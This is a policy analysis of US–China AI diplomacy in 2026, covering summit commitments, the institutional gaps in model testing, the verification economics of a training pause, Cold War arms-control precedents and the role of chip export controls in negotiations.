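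An earlier remark by Bessent fits the pessimistic reading. In June, he said that China would discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead", according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). On this theory, Chinese interest in talks is a reason to compete harder. If Washington would insist on its lead even when certain that China had stopped, the two countries have conflicting aims, and reassurance would not help. But in November Bessent said that the new dialogue with Beijing should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported. This suggests he thinks the two sides don't fully understand each other.

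The dilemma is probably sharpest in military AI. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan describe pressure on both countries to put AI into military operations as fast as possible, and they expect neither to accept binding limits for now.

### Who can test a model and who can make a deal

Asia Society thinks a more practical problem may stop the two governments from cooperating before mistrust does. Its briefing finds that in both countries, the officials who know how to test advanced models have little authority, and those with authority cannot test them. It calls this the expertise-authority gap.

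| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department; energy department laboratories for nuclear risks | Several research institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Controlling releases | No agency with clear responsibility | The Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services and focuses on content and data |
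| Negotiating | The Treasury, under Bessent | The foreign ministry, with trade officials |

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the companies joined voluntarily and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its position in Washington is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. That order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and companies may give the government up to 30 days' access before release for this testing. The order does not cover other dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

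China's foreign ministry has neither the technical staff to assess a model nor the rank to direct the ministries that oversee AI. CAISI's nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, some of which test models, though the network itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for an American agency. American officials listed it as part of the technology contest, which left them with fewer Chinese experts to work with.

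Even a simple agreement to share test results would have to pass through several offices on each side. If CAISI found that a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, it could tell the Treasury, which could tell the Chinese foreign ministry. The ministry would then need to persuade a more powerful agency to act. Asia Society expects better arrangements to take at least one or two years to build, and suggests starting with dangers that both governments already recognise. Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse may be easier to cooperate on than hacking, because neither country wants terrorists to have such weapons, while each suspects the other of hacking it.

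One objection is that frightened governments can find authority quickly. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration had set up a secret system that amounted to licensing advanced models. It had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI had agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The American half of the gap had narrowed within months. But the secrecy creates a new difficulty. A post by China's state broadcaster, which many observers took as Beijing's terms for talks, said that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies, which Washington can hardly do while it keeps those rules secret.

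### The Geneva dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

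The two governments never held a second round of their dialogue. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, but two months later a new administration took office in Washington, and the dialogue and the envoy's position both disappeared. Trump and Xi had to start again in 2026, and that September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

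Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing. Diplomats and White House advisers ran the talks, and no agency with technical knowledge and authority had a stake in continuing them. The timing partly supports this. The two governments did not meet again in the eight months after Geneva, even though both presidents favoured the talks. But an American election was approaching, and Beijing may have preferred to wait for the winner. The incoming administration also disliked the idea of international AI governance, and might have closed even a better-staffed channel.

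The new dialogue depends even more on one person. Bessent leads American policy on both trade with China and AI talks, and the Treasury has traditionally had little role in AI. If he left office, the talks would lose their leader and much of their access to the president at once.

### Research ties

Contacts outside government have lasted better. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, lists those that continue in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019. They published a joint glossary in 2024 and updated it in January 2026, so American and Chinese officials can at least check whether they mean the same thing by a term. Leading scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023 in the International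 Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval.

Li's explanation is that private foundations pay for these meetings, so no government can end them by cutting a budget. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on presidents and shrank when Trump first took office.

Scientists have also kept writing papers together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China became the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still was in 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the data end about when the chip controls began.

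Stanford's AI Index found that the number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2% in 2021. When the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The number of American students in China fell from about 11,600 in 2018–19 to 469 in 2022–23. The pandemic caused much of that fall, but the decline will still leave the United States with fewer mid-career officials in 2035 who have lived in China and read Chinese well.

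Li concedes that the people who attend these dialogues and the people who advise Congress on China mostly move in separate circles, and that no procedure carries the glossary into American technical standards. A better precedent for private contacts influencing governments comes from the Cold War. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The private scientists showed that Soviet officials would admit foreign instruments, which many in Washington had doubted. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them bring into force in 1990 a limit on underground tests that they had signed in 1974.

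Bucknall and colleagues think verification research is one of the safer subjects for rivals to cooperate on today. Joint work on testing models for dangerous abilities is riskier, because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can itself contain sensitive information.

### Why a pause gets harder to check

Better institutions would still face a technical problem that grows with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable. The follower normally advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. Those ideas supply 81% of its progress at first, but this source slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, not six.

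During a pause that both sides respect, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause has the same distance to cover as at the start, but its research runs twice as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 if it starts cheating after one year, and to 5.74 if it starts after two.

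The catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. To see how much inspection this requires, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being caught in time receives 3.2. If the other country catches it in time and resumes development, both are racing again and the cheater receives 1.0. When the chance of catching it in time is *p*, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is less than 2.5 if *p* is above about 0.32.

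Inspectors who have less time must work more intensively to keep that 32% chance of detecting cheating. If they would detect it at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Gan assumes that inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperating has a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, so neither country will accept inspection that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

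| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. From then on, both governments would rather race than accept that cost, even though neither has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

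In Gan's calculation, the agreement holds until month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If inspections cost half as much, it holds through month 31.8, where the calculation stops because the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If they cost twice as much, the agreement never starts. With a two-month delay between detecting a breach and restarting development, the agreement holds only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying it, extends the agreement to month 25.5 because a safer pause is worth more to both.

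All these dates come from figures that Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism, without evidence of how much governments value survival or control. Other reasonable choices give very different dates. In one variant, Gan uses the far higher risk of catastrophe that the underlying scenario assigns to a race. Racing is then so dangerous at first that the leader would not carry out its threat to resume racing, so the agreement cannot begin until month 6.1, and it ends at month 10.4.

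Some of the assumptions also favor the agreement. A 32% chance of detection would deter a calculating government, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% from the first day, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on inspection, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. That spending covers only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which may be the greater loss for two rival militaries.

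Gan also assumes that a follower wins if it overtakes the paused leader, although in the same calibration the leader would still reach the final level of AI first after restarting. If a temporary lead is not decisive, the pause could last longer. The two countries could also slow the decline by agreeing to stop adding chips, but each would then have to let the other count its chips.

The right dates are uncertain, but in every variant Gan tried that left any time to respond, that time had shrunk after two years.

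### What chip controls do to a pause

The length of the pause also depends on how much compute the follower has. Gan's main example assumes that the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. Rhodium Group's estimates suggest that China is in a stronger position. If the US has 6 times as much compute as China and both countries use the same share of it for research, Gan's rule implies that Chinese research runs at 1/√6, or about 41%, of the American speed. In Gan's closest case, where the follower's research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, the agreement lasts only until month 2.5.

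Strict controls that raised the American advantage to 12-fold would cut the Chinese speed to about 29%. Gan's nearest case, 27%, lasts until month 8. These matches are rough, because Rhodium Group counts all compute, not just what developers use for research. Still, they give some support to Amodei's claim that chip controls and a slowdown go together, because a follower with fewer chips needs longer to cheat and the leader can trust it for longer.

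China's drive for self-reliance could later undo this benefit. In Rhodium Group's scenario where Chinese chip production grows fast, the American advantage in 2030 is only fivefold even under strict controls, so the agreement would last no longer than it would with today's ratio. If the controls have given Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed, the controls make a pause easier to check now but harder to check in a few years. Although waiting has considerable option value for many other choices, a government that wanted a verified pause would therefore do better to negotiate while the controls still work than to hold them in reserve.

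### Multiple-warhead missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union missed an opportunity to ban tests of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968. A test ban would have been fairly easy to check, because no general would rely on such a complicated weapon without many test flights, and the other side could watch those flights with radar and ships. After the tests, the warheads sit under the missile's nose cone, where satellites cannot count them.

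The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, when American tests of missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) were well advanced. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both sides to halt such tests. That month American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but tied it to inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet side proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. This would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the Americans could not have checked for hidden production. Neither government worked hard to bridge the difference, and the first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in June.

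American officials had reasons not to want a ban, because they were ahead and extra warheads were a cheap way to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, which removed much of the second reason. But the SALT I agreement on offensive weapons, signed the same day, only froze the number of missile launchers. Within that freeze, the United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. Those 1,046 missiles could hit about 6,600 targets instead of 1,046.

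The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973. The following year Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said he wished he had thought harder about the implications of a world with MIRVs.

By then negotiators had to limit warheads they could not see. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type that had ever flown with MIRVs as carrying them, whatever was inside. The rule caused disputes because at two Soviet bases the silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like the silos for MIRVs. The treaty capped launchers for missiles with MIRVs at 1,200, but the Senate never voted on it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never came into force. START I, signed in 1991, set the first binding limits and let inspectors visit missile bases and count warheads. It took effect in December 1994, 26 years after the first American MIRV test. A 1993 treaty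 to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles never took effect.

The leaders' priorities also contributed to this failure. In 1970 both governments cared more about their own programmes than about a ban, and by the time a ban mattered more to them, testing had removed the easiest way to check one. The comparable stage for AI is training. Training the most capable models currently takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide, whereas a finished model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives. A limit on training is therefore easier to check than a limit on possessing a model, much as a ban on test flights was easier to check than a ban on warheads.

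START I also shows that governments can recover a lost means of verification if they accept enough intrusion. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty five months before the country ceased to exist, and by then each side had about 10,000 strategic warheads.

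## How entrenched rivalries have been reversed

Governments have reversed rivalries that were older and more dangerous than the contest over AI. In 1971 the United States dropped a 21-year trade embargo on China, although the two countries had no diplomatic relations. In 1987 it agreed with the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, although both countries had large arms industries. These cases suggest that the laws and industries of a rivalry do not rule out cooperation.

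### Nixon and the embargo on China

The Truman administration banned trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. By the late 1960s the ban looked permanent. A well-connected lobby defended Taiwan's claim to be the only legitimate government of China, and Congress regularly passed resolutions against giving Beijing a seat at the United Nations. The State Department had driven out several of its best China specialists in the 1950s. Richard Nixon had built his career on anticommunism.

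The Soviet Union gave the United States and China a reason to reconsider their rivalry. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border along the Ussuri River, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Mao came to fear the Soviet Union more than the United States. Nixon wanted help getting out of Vietnam, and he expected Soviet leaders to bargain more seriously if they had to worry about an understanding between the US and China.

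| Date | What the Nixon administration did |
|---|---|
| July 1969 | Let American travellers bring home up to $100 of Chinese goods |
| December 1969 | Let foreign subsidiaries of American firms sell China non-strategic goods |
| March 1971 | Ended passport restrictions on travel to China |
| April 1971 | Eased currency and shipping rules |
| June 1971 | Published a list of goods that American firms could export freely, and allowed imports from China |

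Nixon's early steps toward China were small, and he demanded nothing in return. When American troops entered Cambodia in 1970, China cancelled a round of ambassadors' talks, but Nixon left his concessions in place and the two sides kept exchanging messages through Pakistan. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pretended to fall ill in Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing.

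Secrecy gave opponents no time to organise before Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. It also hurt Japan, an ally that had followed American policy on China for two decades. Its prime minister got only a few minutes' warning of the announcement.

Nixon could end the embargo on trade with China without a vote in Congress because it rested on executive regulations. Tariffs depended on Congress, which in 1951 had required the president to withdraw normal rates from communist countries. Chinese goods therefore faced much higher tariffs until 1980, almost nine years after the embargo ended, when a trade agreement that Congress had approved took effect. The United States also kept its controls on goods with military uses, though in 1972 it eased them to the level it applied to the Soviet Union.

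Trade between the United States and China grew from about $5 million in 1971 to more than $900 million in 1974, mostly American farm goods. It then fell by nearly two-thirds in two years as China bought less grain. It grew steadily only after the governments established full diplomatic relations in 1979. The reversal took about ten years to take effect, although it was complete on paper after two.

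Nixon had some advantages that a president loosening the chip controls would lack. Hardly any American company profited from the embargo on China, while farmers and Boeing stood to gain from ending it. China also had no expensive programme to replace American goods with its own, so it did not need to protect one from imports.

### Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to place 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and, in the meantime, to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet negotiators refused, and walked out in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived.

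Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He wanted to revive an economy in which military spending took somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of output, and he made a series of arms control concessions. In October 1986 he stopped insisting that British and French missiles count towards the American total. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that the United States first accept limits on its missile defence programme. By July he had also agreed to give up shorter-range missiles and the SS-20s in Asia.

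Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each let the other's inspectors watch the destruction and station themselves permanently outside one of its missile plants.

The treaty did little harm to the arms industries, which partly explains why they did not stop it. It covered only about 4% of the two countries' nuclear warheads. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk stopped assembling the SS-20 but kept assembling the longer-range SS-25.

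Gorbachev was also lucky. In May 1987 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss the defence minister and other senior officers. In the United States, Nixon and Kissinger publicly criticised the proposed deal, but opponents found it hard to accuse Reagan of being soft on communism. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

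Historians still dispute how much credit the American missiles deserve. Without them, Reagan would have had nothing to trade for the SS-20s. But their arrival stopped the talks for more than a year, and two Soviet leaders before Gorbachev faced the same missiles and conceded nothing. Most likely, the missiles gave Gorbachev something to gain from a deal he wanted mainly for other reasons. NATO also helped by saying from the start what it would accept in return for giving up the missiles.

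The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles without limit.

### How rivalries end

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a government to start reconciling with a rival that does not trust it. The government announces a series of small friendly steps and takes them on schedule, whether or not the rival responds. The rival must be able to see each step, and none may leave the government open to attack. If the rival reciprocates, the government takes larger steps. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds in proportion and then returns to the schedule. A long series of steps that require some sacrifice is harder to fake than a single gesture.

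President John Kennedy came close to trying this in a June 1963 speech, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet press published the speech in full, and within two months the two countries had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. But both then tested heavily underground, and the Soviet Union continued a large missile programme. Gorbachev had less success with the same method. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987.

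Charles Kupchan, a political scientist, compared about twenty attempts at lasting peace in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010). The successful ones usually began when a country under pressure elsewhere conceded something to one of its rivals. Both sides then practiced restraint, contact between their societies widened, and finally each came to describe the other differently. Britain, worried about other powers, gave way to the United States in a series of disputes between 1896 and 1903, and war between them became unthinkable. Kupchan argues that diplomacy drives this process and trade deepens it later, so commerce alone is unlikely to end a rivalry.

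He also found that lasting peace depends on governments that accept limits on their own power, compatible social orders, and some sense of a common culture, but does not require democracy. Britain and Japan's 1902 alliance ended after two decades, and China and the Soviet Union fell out within about ten years of their 1950 alliance.

The United States and China meet Kupchan's conditions poorly, so his study gives little reason to expect a lasting friendship. But they met them just as poorly in 1971, and the US embargo on China still ended. An agreement to test AI models together, or even to pause training, would require much less than friendship. The INF Treaty required only that the Soviet Union and the United States give up particular weapons and let inspectors check.

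Nixon, Mao, Gorbachev and the British leaders of the 1890s were all more worried about another problem than about the rival they made concessions to. The leaders who moved first could also act before their opponents at home could stop them. Leaders lost this ability during the US–Soviet détente of the 1970s. Congress attached the Jackson–Vanik conditions to trade, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II.

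For AI, the most plausible problem larger than the rivalry is a system that neither government can control. According to Xinhua's readout of the September talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said humans must keep control of AI, and Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) nonetheless describes Trump as resisting curbs on AI. Neither leader has yet acted as though AI worries him more than the other country does.

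### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became more prominent each time.

At the Beijing summit on 13–15 May, the two leaders set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The list of results in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) includes 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases but does not mention AI. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), the leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at China's Fudan University, credits the meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

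The United States was taking hostile steps around the same time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, and that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese refineries. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, noted that neither side announced new export controls or tariffs and that the structure of the relationship did not change.

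杨 (2026) reports in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* that American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI just before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September, as part of their trade negotiations. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel, but nobody explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

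Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November lasted about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent described the understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day.

The two governments do not appear to have signed anything about AI at any of the three summits. Their other commitments vary widely in how firmly each side has endorsed them.

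| Commitment | Who has confirmed it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade | Both governments | First meeting, by video, on 13 November; tariff cuts not final |
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in published lists | One round before the Washington summit; the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in published lists | No reported use |
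| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Both governments, as work in progress | No reported signing |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Neither government has explained how it will work |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A press report | No published text |

According to the official Chinese list of the September results, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the two armed forces will sign the military memorandum as soon as possible.

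Even the Board of Trade has been slow. The White House said in September that the board had begun operating, CBS News reported. But China's commerce ministry described the November video call as the board's first meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts, which cover about $30 billion of imports in each direction, will probably have to wait for the leaders' fourth meeting of the year, in Miami in mid-December.

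The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful comparison for the AI incident channel. The hotline agreement specified the circuits, the cable route and a radio backup, and the line was working ten weeks after the agreement was signed. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, there was no public sign that the AI channel had opened. A telegraph link is easier to agree on because its users do not need to decide in advance what counts as an emergency.

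The AI talks also depend on the trade-war truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Officials held the first round on AI within the trade negotiations, and Bessent leads the American side in both, so a collapse of the truce would probably interrupt the AI talks too.

### The American and Chinese texts

The two governments' September lists are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together, but they name the dialogue differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's government published its version the next day and called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

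For now, the difference in wording mostly reflects Trump's taste. He dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field. But researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so an administration that wanted to narrow the incident channel could later claim that it covered only those systems.

The dates also differ slightly, with the next round due in November in the Chinese text and by November in the American one. Yonhap took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the second round of the dialogue was part of an hour-long conversation that also covered trade and Taiwan.

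A less noticeable change is in how Washington describes the relationship as a whole. In May the White House called it a constructive relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September it added "respect", the word that China puts first. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and that on AI the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". By that definition, the American policy of keeping a lead by withholding chips is unfair. Washington has accepted the phrase but not Wang's definition, so each government can later accuse the other of failing to honor it.

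The American and Chinese accounts differ most on the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account contains nothing about military decisions or "minimum guardrails". It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which might eventually include AI.

Xi may well have agreed in person to what Bessent described, since it extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But China could easily disregard an understanding that the US government has described only on television.

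### Do chip controls block agreement or make it possible?

Chinese officials and some American scholars think the controls are an obstacle. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet 中国经济网, argues that technological barriers leave less room for cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Ryan Hass, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, adds that the controls used up leverage, because a China that depended on American chips would have had more to lose from, for example, attacking Taiwan.

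Bessent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, take the opposite view. They think that China negotiates because it is behind, and that a lead gives the United States room to be careful.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model that partly supports each view. Two countries choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are evenly matched and fear each other more than the technology, both race. A country with a comfortable lead may pause, but the follower may then see a chance to overtake it.

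A simplified version with invented odds shows the problem. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the other country pauses, a country that races has an expected payoff equal to its chance of winning multiplied by (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

| Country | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Pauses when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 50% | 90% | 2.0 |
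| Leader | 90% | 100% | any value |
| Follower | 10% | 50% | 4.3 |

A bigger lead makes the leader willing to pause however small it thinks the danger is. But the follower must fear catastrophe more than twice as much as it would need to if the countries were level before it will pause. That threshold depends on how much racing improves the follower's odds of winning. If racing raised its chance only from 10% to 20%, it would pause once *C* passed 2.3.

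The follower would also pause at a lower value of *C* if losing were less painful. If the loser could count on half the value of winning, the threshold would fall from 4.3 to about 1.7. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a pause. On this reasoning, chip controls help produce an agreement only if the United States also offers China a share of the gains from leading, and China believes the offer. That share might include access to chips or finished models.

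The two governments did not agree on less after the controls were tightened than after they were loosened, which suggests that the controls did not block every kind of agreement.

| Period | American chip policy | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened | Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks |
| 2024 | Controls stayed in force, and tightened in December | Geneva talks in May; statement on nuclear weapons in November |
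| December 2025–May 2026 | Opened the way for H200 sales | Discussion in Beijing, nothing signed |
| June–September 2026 | Continued to license H200 sales | Regular dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026 | Tightened three days before the summit | Reported understanding on military AI |

Five periods are too few to prove much, and many other things changed between them. Still, in other cases Beijing has broken off talks over Taiwan. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It has mostly answered chip controls with economic measures, such as its limits on rare earths. Melanie Sisson, another contributor to the Brookings collection, suggests that further controls now do less diplomatic damage because the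 2022 controls badly hurt the relationship and China has since adjusted to them.

The AI agreements between the US and China so far have required little of either government. Holding talks was easy, and neither country wanted to let a machine launch a nuclear war. US export controls could still block an agreement that required inspectors in data centres, because China would have to trust a government that is trying to slow it down. Nobody has formally proposed such an agreement, so whether the controls would block one is untested.

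The leverage view has a different weakness. The United States has been ahead throughout, so the fact that China negotiated does not show that the American lead was the reason. There is some evidence that the reason was fear of more controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (May 2026) judged that Beijing was trying to forestall new ones. If so, the November rule weakened that motive, since six months of summits had not prevented it.

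The United States has also used its leverage for other purposes. It suspended the affiliates rule in return for China easing its limits on rare earths, and it asked for a quarter of the revenue from the H200. The Chinese concessions that Washington announced in Beijing concerned planes, beef and other farm goods. As far as the public record shows, no American official has offered to loosen a chip control in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety, the equivalent of what NATO did in 1979.

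Washington could make an offer in secret, as in 1971, and Beijing might refuse a public one. It has already turned away many of the H200 chips Washington approved. Beijing would be most likely to accept an offer involving something China still cannot make well, such as training chips or the tools for making them. The MATCH Act and the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent a president from offering much of that equipment.

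## Designing controls that can be reversed

How Congress and BIS write a chip control now partly determines whether a later president can offer to lift it in exchange for concessions from Beijing. The simplest device is an expiry date, which Congress put on its general export control laws for most of the period since the Second World War.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes a statute easier to end, because its supporters have to win another vote to keep it rather than only block its repeal.

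The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it for almost 20 years with few changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Its successor lapsed in 1976, and President Gerald Ford kept the controls in place under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress passed a new act in 1979. Whenever that one lapsed, presidents declared an emergency to keep the controls in place, so they continued from 1994 to 2018 even though the act was in force for only ten months of that period, from November 2000 to August 2001.

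*The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that each emergency needed an annual notice to continue. After 2001, any president could therefore have let the controls end by not issuing the notice one August, but none did. When Congress passed the permanent 2018 act, a transition clause in the U.S. Code kept the old rules and licences in effect.

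The deadlines did make Congress review the law periodically. In 1969 it replaced the near-embargo of the 1949 act with a looser system, and in 1977 it decided that controls should no longer depend solely on whether a country was communist. Détente and complaints from exporters were the main reasons, but the deadlines gave Congress an occasion to act.

Some laws with expiration dates do lapse. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because its supporters could not pass a renewal. Gun owners strongly opposed the ban, and no president could have extended it by decree.

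### What an 18-month chip ban would change

The ban on Blackwell-class chips that congressional leaders want in the defence bill resembles the export control acts more than the rifle ban. BIS already refuses to license these chips for China under its own rules, which would remain in force after the ban ended. The chips would still be illegal to sell there, but the president would regain the power to change the rules.

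An extension of the ban seems more likely than not. It would otherwise lapse in mid-2028, during a presidential campaign, when few politicians would want to defend letting it go. Congress has also passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so supporters could easily add a renewal to the December 2027 bill.

How long a ban lasts in practice depends on how likely Congress is to renew it. If the chance of renewal is 50% each time, an 18-month ban lasts three years on average. If it is 90%, the average is 15 years, and a Chinese chipmaker would plan much as it would under a permanent ban.

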